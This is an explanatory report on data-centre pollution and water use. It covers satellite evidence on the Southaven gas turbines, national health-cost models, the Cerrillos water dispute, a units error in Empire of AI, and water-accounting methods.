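Ground monitors have also recorded pollution over longer periods. In about six months of monitoring in South Memphis, a community project found that particle pollution exceeded federal standards for days at a time, according to News From The States. Near the Southaven turbines, four months of readings around one resident's house exceeded the daily standard for fine particles about a third of the time, according to Scientific American. Neither set of readings established how much of the pollution came from the turbines.

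### A stronger test at Southaven

Qiang and colleagues designed their satellite study of Southaven to separate the turbines from everything else. They used two calculations:

near-field excess = nitrogen dioxide within 5 km − nitrogen dioxide 10 to 20 km away

change = excess in 2026 − average excess in 2024 and 2025

The first subtraction removes pollution that affects the whole city, and the second removes pollution from nearby sources that were there before the turbines, such as roads. The researchers compared the same days and hours in each year to limit the effect of the seasons.

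From April to July 2026 the excess rose by 49% of the earlier average level near the turbines (95% confidence interval roughly 26% to 74%). It did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, before most of the turbines arrived. Qiang and colleagues also used a second satellite to compare Southaven with 655 other urban locations in the United States, and found that Southaven's increase was the most unusual.

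Other checks also suggest that the turbines caused the excess. It extended downwind, fell by half within about 4 km, and grew as xAI added units without SCR. It was largest in weak wind, which lets exhaust from a local source linger. Two other power stations in the area would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it. This evidence is much better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it concerns the Southaven turbines and does not show how much Colossus 1 polluted in 2024.

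About 116,000 people live in the area where nitrogen dioxide rose most. About 76% of them are Black, and 27% live below the poverty line. Two-thirds live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. The nearest government nitrogen dioxide monitor with recent data is 25 km away.

To estimate harm to health, which the satellites did not measure, Qiang and colleagues first used the turbines' models and running hours to estimate their emissions at about 1,900 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year. They then used an air quality model to estimate that the resulting particles would cause 4.4 early deaths a year, valued at $49 million. Half of these deaths would occur more than about 150 km away, so most of the people at risk from the particles do not live in the nitrogen dioxide hotspot.

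A second air quality model gave 6.0 deaths, and using a more recent study of how particles affect mortality raised the main estimate to 8.5. None of these figures includes ozone, particles that the turbines emit directly, or asthma from nitrogen dioxide, so the full effect is probably larger.

The lawsuit alleges much higher emissions, over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Running hours could explain most of the difference. The study's emission rates imply that the turbines generated about 590 MW on average, far below their capacity. At full power all year, they would emit well over 5,000 tons.

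### From national electricity use to deaths and dollars

The best-known national estimate comes from Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, which they first released as *The Unpaid Toll*. Unlike the Southaven study, it covers all US data centres, most of which get their electricity from the grid. The calculation has six steps:

1. Electricity. The researchers take Berkeley Lab's total of 176 TWh for 2023 and divide it among 14 grid regions.
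2. Emissions. If data centres use 5% of a region's electricity, they are assigned 5% of the pollution from its power stations. The researchers add emissions from diesel backup generators, which they assume reach 10% of the permitted amount.
3. Dispersion. COBRA, a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), contains a large table of how much a tonne of pollution from one place raises particle levels in each county.
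4. Exposure. COBRA combines the change in each county with the number of people who live there.
5. Deaths and illness. A formula from studies of large populations converts the exposure into early deaths. Similar formulas cover asthma symptoms, heart attacks and other illnesses.
6. Dollars. COBRA assigns a value to each death and illness and adds them up.

For deaths, the fifth step is

extra deaths = usual deaths × (1 − e^(−β × increase in PM2.5))

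where β measures how dangerous the particles are. Suppose a county usually has 10,000 deaths a year and its PM2.5 level rises by 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre. The low value of β, 0.00639, gives 6.4 extra deaths, and the high value, 0.01133, gives 11.3. The choice of β alone therefore changes the result by a factor of almost 1.8.

| Year and scenario | Electricity | Early deaths | Health cost | Cost per household |
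|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 TWh | 433 (320–546) | $6.7 billion | $47 |
| 2028, low growth | 325 TWh | 705 (529–880) | $11.7 billion | $79 |
| 2028, high growth | 580 TWh | 1,262 (947–1,576) | $20.9 billion | $142 |

The study's headline figure of more than $20 billion a year is for its high-growth case in 2028. Health costs are about $36 per megawatt-hour in both of its cases for that year, so the totals differ almost entirely because the forecasts of electricity use differ. If US data centres kept growing at their 2025 rate, they would use 425 TWh in 2028, and the same method would give about 920 deaths and $15 billion in health costs.

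### The assumptions that matter most

Backup generators account for only $0.5 billion of the $6.7 billion total for 2023. In Virginia, they emitted about 7% of the permitted amount that year, not far from the assumed 10%. A long power cut could raise their share, because many diesel generators would run at once.

The pollution from power stations matters far more. COBRA's emissions data are based on rules in force in May 2018. If power stations have become cleaner than those rules implied, the estimate is too high. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this adds substantial uncertainty and recommend repeating the analysis.

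They also use average rather than marginal emissions, and the two can differ greatly for air pollution. Without pollution controls, a coal plant emits about 13 times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as a gas plant, according to figures from Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid. New demand that keeps an old coal plant open could therefore do much more harm than estimates based on average emissions indicate.

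The dollar totals also depend on the value placed on a death. The 2023 cost comes to about $15 million per death, including the cost of illness, compared with about $11 million in the Southaven study. The studies use dollars from different years as well, so the death counts are easier to compare than the costs.

In the 2026 version of the study, Han and colleagues describe the national impact as modest, at about 1.3% of the health cost of burning fuel in US power stations, factories and buildings. They add that their results are model estimates, not observed illness, and that nobody should use them to support or oppose a particular data centre.

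Even so, the health cost per household in the worst-affected county is about seven times the national average. Several counties in West Virginia rank high, partly because their coal plants supply data centres in Virginia, so a county can bear much of the health cost without having many data centres of its own.

### What goes wrong when Memphis is multiplied

If each of the 2,132 US data centres that Guidi and colleagues studied caused 4.4 deaths a year, the main estimate for the Southaven turbines, the total would be about 9,400. That is about 22 times the 433 deaths in the national estimate for 2023.

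Scaling by electricity instead gives a national figure that is too low. An average of 590 MW is about 5.1 TWh a year, so the Southaven estimate is about 0.85 deaths per terawatt-hour. At that rate, 176 TWh would cause 150 deaths, about a third of the national estimate. The Southaven figure is lower partly because it covers only nitrogen oxides, while the national one includes sulphur dioxide and soot from coal.

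Scaling up Southaven's health costs does not give a reliable national estimate, mainly because few other data centres generate their own electricity. The IEA says most prefer a grid connection. The pollution from their electricity comes from many power stations, some of them hundreds of kilometres away.

Per megawatt-hour, the Southaven turbines without SCR emit more than twice as much nitrogen oxide as the power stations that would meet extra demand on the regional grid, while those with SCR emit less than a quarter as much.

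| Source of electricity | Nitrogen oxides per MWh |
|---|---|
| Southaven turbines without SCR | 0.46 kg |
| Regional grid, for extra demand | 0.18 kg |
| Southaven turbines with SCR | 0.04 kg |
| Turbines with SCR at a data centre in Abilene, Texas | 0.02 kg |

Units without SCR generated 78% of the Southaven electricity but 98% of the nitrogen oxides. When Qiang and colleagues also counted sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the Southaven turbines did about as much damage per megawatt-hour as the grid, because the grid's coal plants emit so much of both.

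The harm from a tonne of nitrogen oxides also varies by place, because it depends on how many people breathe the resulting pollution. Suppose two sites generate the same amount of electricity, but the first uses turbines without SCR, while the second uses turbines with SCR and has a fifth as many people downwind. If damage rises in proportion to emissions and population, the first site does about 58 times as much harm.

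Han and colleagues tested how much location affects the health costs of electricity from the grid. They used a computer program to move work among one technology company's 13 US data centre locations, keeping the total amount of computing the same and letting no site use more than 1.5 times its original electricity. Choosing the places and times with the lowest health costs reduced the estimated cost by 26%, from $393 million to $290 million a year, but reduced carbon emissions by only 1%.

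### What goes wrong when Memphis is dismissed

The Southaven turbines are unusual today, but other developers plan similar projects. The IEA estimates that data centres will have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity by 2030, which is 8 to 15 times the capacity of the Southaven turbines.

Developers have proposed much more capacity. US gas projects intended to power data centres directly reached 189 GW in the first half of 2026, according to Global Energy Monitor figures cited by Qiang and colleagues. Nearly half of the proposed equipment is simple-cycle turbines or piston engines, which emit more per megawatt-hour than combined-cycle plants. Many of these projects may never open. Most on-site projects had not started construction when the IEA checked, and because gas turbines are in short supply, getting power on site will not always be quicker than getting it from the grid.

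At Southaven's location and level of use, each gigawatt of turbines without SCR causes about 3.4 early deaths a year. At that rate, 15 to 27 GW would cause 51 to 92 early deaths a year. If all the turbines had SCR that removed 90% of their nitrogen oxides, the number would fall to between 5 and 9. These figures are only illustrative because other sites will have different numbers of people downwind and many turbines will run for more hours. Even the higher range is small compared with the hundreds of deaths that Han and colleagues attribute to grid electricity, but local exposure to nitrogen dioxide could still be high around each site.

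The rules that apply to temporary turbines are not peculiar to Memphis either. New federal standards let eligible turbines that stay in one place for up to 24 months emit nitrogen oxides at up to 25 parts per million, compared with 2 parts per million for the permanent plant in Southaven. The turbines can then move to another site. Qiang and colleagues calculated whether the health benefits of fitting SCR to a new turbine would cover the cost:

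| Period counted | Where damage is counted | Benefits ÷ costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | All states | 0.18 |
| 2 years | All states | 0.33–0.34 |
| 30 years | All states | 1.49–1.62 |
| 30 years | Mississippi only | 0.27–0.29 |

SCR is worth its cost over a turbine's working life, but not if a regulator counts only the benefits during a temporary stay, or only those to its own state's residents. If each regulator considers only the turbine's stay at one site, the turbine could run for decades at a series of sites without SCR. Qiang and colleagues suggest emission standards that continue to apply when a turbine moves. A federal proposal on mobile turbines could set such standards. It went to the White House for review in October 2026.

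## Data centre water use, from one district of Santiago to worldwide totals

Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water, which can put them in competition with nearby homes and farms. One dispute is in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, where Google applied in 2019 to build a $200 million data centre. A best-selling book's later comparison of the project's water use with that of local residents was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

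### The dispute in Cerrillos

Google's first design used cooling towers, in which some of the warm water from the building evaporates and cools the rest. The water would have come from three wells on the site. According to the ruling of Santiago's environmental court (Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, 2024), Google's calculations assumed a maximum flow of 169 litres per second.

The wells draw from the Santiago Central aquifer. Chile's water authority restricted new pumping rights there in 2005 and banned them in November 2019, because existing commitments exceeded what the aquifer could sustainably supply. Google could still pump because it held older rights, which it had moved to the site from other wells.

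In January 2020 the water authority objected to the project because Google's model predicted that water levels would fall by 60 centimetres, and the authority could not rule out significant harm. A week later, after the environmental regulator asked it to clarify, it reversed its position. It reasoned that the previous wells had probably been in use, since nobody had paid the fee that Chile charges for unused water rights. If so, Google would only be moving existing pumping from one place to another, with no effect on the aquifer.

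That argument is reasonable if the old wells were pumping at the same rate, but the authority admitted it had no field data to confirm this. It also expected levels in neighbours' wells to fall. The regulator still approved the project on 24 February 2020.

Fourteen residents and the municipality challenged the permit. In 2022 Google proposed replacing the cooling towers with air cooling, which would need no groundwater, and all the challengers except one resident withdrew, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google Data Center v Evaluation Commission*. On 26 February 2024 the court ruled on the original design, partly annulling the permit and ordering a new assessment of the aquifer that took climate change into account. The court found that the evidence did not rule out serious harm, but it did not find that the data centre would exhaust the aquifer.

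Google announced in September 2024 that it would redesign the project from scratch (Reuters, *Google takes Chile data center plans back to square one*, 2024). The new design uses air cooling, according to Belaich's *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (2026). In October 2026 the regulator decided that the project needs no environmental assessment (BioBioChile, *SEA resuelve que Google no debe pasar por evaluación ambiental*, 2026). The site's 44 diesel engines do not trigger one because they are only for backup, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026).

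Residents' groups remain opposed. In August 2026 civil organisations asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile for rule changes that let data centres avoid assessment. According to Roa Núñez's *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones* (2026), one change raised the fuel storage limit to 1,000 tonnes. The objections now concern noise, heat and the risk that diesel will contaminate the aquifer (El Ciudadano, *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos*, 2026).

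### A comparison that was a thousand times too large

In *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI and its industry, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that the Cerrillos data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. The calculation was

169 litres per second × 31,536,000 seconds in a year = 5.33 billion litres

5.33 billion litres ÷ 5.10 million litres used by residents = 1,045

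The second figure cannot be right. Shared among 88,000 people over 365 days, 5.10 million litres is 0.16 litres per person per day, less than a glass of water. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, pointed this out in November 2025 and suggested, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, that the utility had reported cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres.

Hao had asked the utility for the figure in litres and found the reply strange. A colleague queried the units but got no answer, and Chilean journalists and organisations then vouched for the number, according to the exchange between Hao and Masley below the post. Masley's best evidence was another document from the same utility, which put total sales at 54.1 million cubic metres for an area of about 650,000 people. Cerrillos accounted for about a tenth of demand, and a tenth of those sales is close to 5.10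 million cubic metres.

Hao (2025) confirmed the mistake and corrected the book in December, and WIRED (2025) also covered it. With the right units, residents used 5.10 billion litres in 2019, or 159 litres each per day, and the data centre could use 1.045 times as much as all residents combined. The corrected text says the data centre could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos.

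Masley considers even this misleading, because 169 litres per second is a maximum. Treating it as typical use is like multiplying a data centre's electrical capacity by the hours in a year. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had a permit for about the same maximum but used 275 million gallons in a year, roughly a fifth of the permitted amount. Masley therefore suggests about 1 million gallons a day for Cerrillos, or 1.39 billion litres a year (the post gives 1.77 billion, a multiplication error).

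Google's existing data centre in Quilicura, another district of Santiago, used 461 million litres of water in 2024, according to Grupo de Diarios América's *¿Qué tanta agua usan los data centers hoy en Chile?*.

| Basis for the data centre's use | Litres per year | Compared with Cerrillos residents |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow, residents' use in the wrong units | 5.33 billion | 1,045 times |
| Maximum flow, correct units | 5.33 billion | 1.05 times |
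| Masley's estimate of normal use | 1.39 billion | 0.27 times |
| Actual use at Quilicura | 0.46 billion | 0.09 times |

Hao declined to reduce the maximum because there is no agreed figure for the reduction and companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon in Spain to raise the limit for three existing data centres by 48%. A regulator deciding whether to grant a permit should consider the maximum, as the Chilean court did, but an estimate of how much water the site would probably have used needs a lower figure. One site in Oregon is weak evidence for how much lower.

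Both writers also compared the project with the wrong supply. The book said that the water would come from the district's public source, and Masley calculated that normal use would add 3% to demand on the municipal system. But the court's ruling describes private wells, so the project's water use still needs to be compared with the amount that the aquifer can replace each year.

### Withdrawal and consumption

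Water withdrawal is the amount that someone takes from a river, lake, aquifer or pipe. Water consumption is the part that does not return to the local source, usually because it evaporates. A power station that warms river water and returns it withdraws a lot but consumes little, while a cooling tower consumes most of what it withdraws.

A data centre uses water directly on its own site, mainly for cooling, and indirectly at the power stations that supply its electricity. Some estimates also include water used by the factories that make its chips.

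The invented data centre from the first section uses 438 GWh of electricity a year. In this example, it takes 500 million litres of water and evaporates 400 million. Its electricity comes from power stations that withdraw 40 litres per kilowatt-hour and consume 2.

| | Withdrawal, million litres | Consumption, million litres |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre's own site | 500 | 400 |
| Power stations | 17,520 | 876 |
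| Total | 18,020 | 1,276 |

These figures all describe the same facility, but the largest is 45 times the smallest. A headline that mentions only the water the data centre "uses" could refer to any of them.

*Empire of AI* also reported water withdrawal as consumption when it said that AI could consume 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, by Li, Yang and colleagues, including Shaolei Ren, at the University of California, Riverside, and elsewhere, gave that figure for withdrawal, most of it at power stations. Masley noticed that the paper's next sentence gives consumption, which is about a tenth as much.

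| Projection for AI worldwide in 2027 | Billion litres |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal, data centres and power stations | 4,200–6,600 |
| Consumption, data centres and power stations | 380–600 |
| Consumption at data centres only, as cited by Masley | 150–280 |

The last row is the least certain. Masley also says that only about 15% of the water AI consumes in an average US location is used on site, which would put on-site consumption at 57 to 90 billion litres. Hao has changed "consume" to "use" and added that the water goes to power generation as well as cooling.

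The distinction also matters for judging air cooling. Systems that use less water generally need more electricity, as the engineer Andrés Díaz told the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio. If air cooling raised the hypothetical data centre's electricity use by 10%, its power stations would consume an extra 88 million litres of water, while the site would save 400 million. With solar power, the extra consumption would be close to zero. The saving also helps the aquifer under the site, while the power stations may draw their extra water from places where it is plentiful.

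The switch also creates noise nearby, because cooling fans run continuously. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid cite sound measurements of 40 to 59 decibels in communities near data centres. The US Environmental Protection Agency has an outdoor guideline of 55 decibels, averaged over day and night.

### From a bottle of water to five drops

The claim that a chatbot "drinks" a bottle of water also comes from Li and colleagues. They estimated that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, consumed 500 millilitres of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers, or 10 to 50 millilitres per answer, depending on where and when it ran. People often repeat this as one bottle per question, which overstates the estimate by at least a factor of ten.

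For an average US location, the calculation starts from 4 Wh per answer:

1. Cooling the servers takes 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour, or 2.2 millilitres per answer.
2. Overheads raise the electricity by 17%, and generating it consumes 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, which adds 14.7 millilitres.
3. The total is 16.9 millilitres, so a 500-millilitre bottle covers about 30 answers.

Along with its energy measurement, Google reported that a median Gemini text prompt consumes 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. That figure counts only the water its data centres consume for cooling.

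The water estimate for GPT-3 is 65 times Google's, for two reasons. Li and colleagues assumed nearly 17 times as much energy per answer, and they also counted water used at power stations, which makes their water per kilowatt-hour about four times Google's. Most of the energy difference comes from an older model and an assumption that is too high for an ordinary chatbot answer today.

Google's narrow boundary excludes the water consumed in generating electricity, which is more than the water it includes. At 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating 0.24 Wh for one prompt would consume another 0.75 millilitres, for a total of about 1 millilitre. Google's actual figure would depend on which power stations supply it. With this water included, a 500-millilitre bottle would cover about 500 prompts instead of 30.

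Mistral AI estimates 45 millilitres of water per answer and Google estimates 0.26 millilitres, both excluding training. Mistral's figure is higher partly because it comes from a life-cycle study, which also counts the manufacture of equipment, so comparing the two directly would reveal little about which company's model needs more cooling.

At Google's rate per prompt, a billion prompts a day would consume 95 million litres of cooling water a year, about a fifth of what the Quilicura data centre used in 2024. As with electricity, short text answers are too small a part of the work to explain total water use.

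### National and world totals

Berkeley Lab's 2024 report put the direct water consumption of US data centres at about 66 billion litres in 2023. Generating their electricity consumed roughly another 800 billion litres, about 12 times the direct amount, at about 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour.

In *The AI water issue is fake*, as quoted by Willison, Masley's own estimate for the same year is 200 to 250 million gallons a day, or 280 to 350 billion litres a year. That is about a third of Berkeley Lab's combined total. Much of the difference is probably due to how hydroelectric dams are treated. Studies often count the water that evaporates from a reservoir as water used to generate the dam's electricity. Masley objects that the reservoir also collects rain, and says that this evaporation makes up about two-thirds of AI's total water use in similar studies.

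The objection is partly right, because many reservoirs also store water for farms and cities and would lose water to evaporation even if the dam generated no electricity. But leaving out all of the evaporation understates the water use of reservoirs built mainly for power. There is no neutral way to divide the evaporation between electricity and other uses, so a range is better than a single figure.

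| Estimate of water consumption | Billion litres per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, 2023 | 66 | US data centres, on site |
| Masley, 2023 | 280–350 | US data centres |
| Berkeley Lab, 2023 | about 870 | US data centres and their power stations |
| IEA, 2025 report | about 560 | All data centres worldwide, including electricity supply |
| De Vries-Gao, 2025 | 313–765 | AI worldwide, including power stations |

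In the table, Berkeley Lab's total for the United States exceeds the IEA's for the whole world, mainly because Berkeley Lab assigns more water to each unit of electricity. The IEA's 560 billion litres is about 1.3 litres for every kilowatt-hour that data centres used in 2024, whereas Berkeley Lab's total comes to 4.9 litres per kilowatt-hour.

De Vries-Gao's range for AI's water use is based on the same low and high power estimates as the study's carbon range. Both ends work out to 3.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, so the range reflects uncertainty about how much electricity AI uses, but not about how much water each kilowatt-hour takes. The midpoint is about 540 billion litres. At the IEA's 1.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, it would be about 190 billion.

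All of these totals are small compared with other uses. According to the figure Masley uses, Americans consume about 132 billion gallons of fresh water a day, or 182,000 billion litres a year. Data centres directly consume 0.04% of that. Adding Berkeley Lab's indirect figure raises the share to nearly 0.5%, but this is probably too high because the national total may not count reservoir evaporation in the same way.

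People worldwide withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, and farming takes about 70% of it, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The 2027 withdrawal that Li and colleagues project, 4.2 to 6.6 cubic kilometres, would be 0.1% to 0.17% of that total, and farming withdraws more than 400 times as much.

Local comparisons can also make data centres' water use look small. Masley cites an estimate by the non-profit Circle of Blue that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, would use 905 million gallons in 2025. That is 0.12% of the county's water use, while golf courses use nearly 4%. In Iowa, Microsoft's data centres used 11.5 million gallons in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4 there. Masley calculates that about 70 acres of maize would have used as much. But those 11.5 million gallons were 6% of the local water district's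 supply, and most maize there grows on rain rather than water from the pipes that serve homes.

### Why a litre in a dry place counts for more

Power grids can carry electricity hundreds of kilometres, but water is heavy and cheap, so cities rarely bring it from far outside their own river basin. Because a litre saved in Ireland does not help Santiago, the total number of litres used across different basins is a poor measure of harm, even though it is physically correct.

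Stress-weighted accounting tries to correct for this by multiplying each litre consumed by a local scarcity factor. In a widely used method called AWARE, published by Boulay and colleagues in 2018, the factor is

scarcity factor = world average of remaining water ÷ remaining water in the local basin

Remaining water is the water left per square metre after people and ecosystems have met their needs. The method limits the factor to between 0.1 and 100. Suppose two data centres each consume 400 million litres, one in a basin with twice the world average of remaining water and the other in a basin with a fortieth of that average.

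| Basin | Consumption | Scarcity factor | Weighted consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 400 million litres | 0.5 | 200 million |
| Dry | 400 million litres | 40 | 16,000 million |

The dry site accounts for half of the litres but 99% of the weighted total. Saving 100 million litres there would reduce the weighted total 80 times as much as saving the same amount at the other site.

Siddik, Shehabi and Marston applied this kind of weighting to US data centres in *The environmental footprint of data centers in the United States* (2021). The weighted total was more than twice the unweighted one, so the industry drew disproportionately on water-scarce basins. About a fifth of direct consumption came from moderately or highly stressed basins. The data predate the growth of generative AI, and newer sites may differ. Masley expects high water prices to push companies towards other cooling methods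 in dry places. That may be happening in Chile, where the head of the industry's trade association says that no data centre built in the past five years consumes water continuously. The environmental group FIMA credits the change to the communities that objected.

A weighted litre is an index, not a volume of water, so it can't be used to tell whether a town will run short. Averaging over a whole basin also leaves out differences between aquifers, and an annual figure leaves out the effect of a dry summer. Data centres usually need the most cooling water in hot weather, when rivers are low and gardens and farms also need the most.

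Even at its maximum flow, the original Cerrillos project would have taken about one part in 750,000 of the world's water withdrawals. But it would have pumped from an aquifer whose users already held rights to more water than rain and rivers replaced, during a drought that had lasted more than a decade. Whether this would have caused a shortage depended on the old wells, the recharge rate and the neighbours' wells, none of which appear in national or world totals.

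### More than a quarter of a city's water

A town's water supply can be limited by its wells, treatment plants and pipes, even if it is next to a large river. The Dalles, the Oregon city whose data centres Masley used for comparison, is on the Columbia River. City records released in 2022, after a legal dispute with The Oregonian newspaper, showed that Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

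Google used only about a fifth of the maximum it was allowed, but it was still by far the most important single influence on the city's demand. The first fact is useful for estimating how much water a new data centre will use, and the second for planning the city's supply. Neither is evidence that residents went without water. Google agreed to pay for an expansion of the system, and a large customer can help finance pipes and wells just as it can share the fixed costs of a power grid.

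A similar data centre would use a much smaller share of a large city's supply. Google originally planned to take up to 2 million gallons of drinking water a day for a data centre in Uruguay, as much as 55,000 people use. That was 1.5% of the roughly 132 million gallons a day supplied by the system that serves Montevideo, and Masley thinks normal use would have been nearer 0.3%. The public learned the figure only in 2023, after a researcher sued the environment ministry, which had treated it as confidential. That year a severe drought left much of Montevideo with salty tap water, and thousands of people protested against Google and other industrial users. Google later switched the design to waterless cooling and cut the data centre to a third of its planned size.
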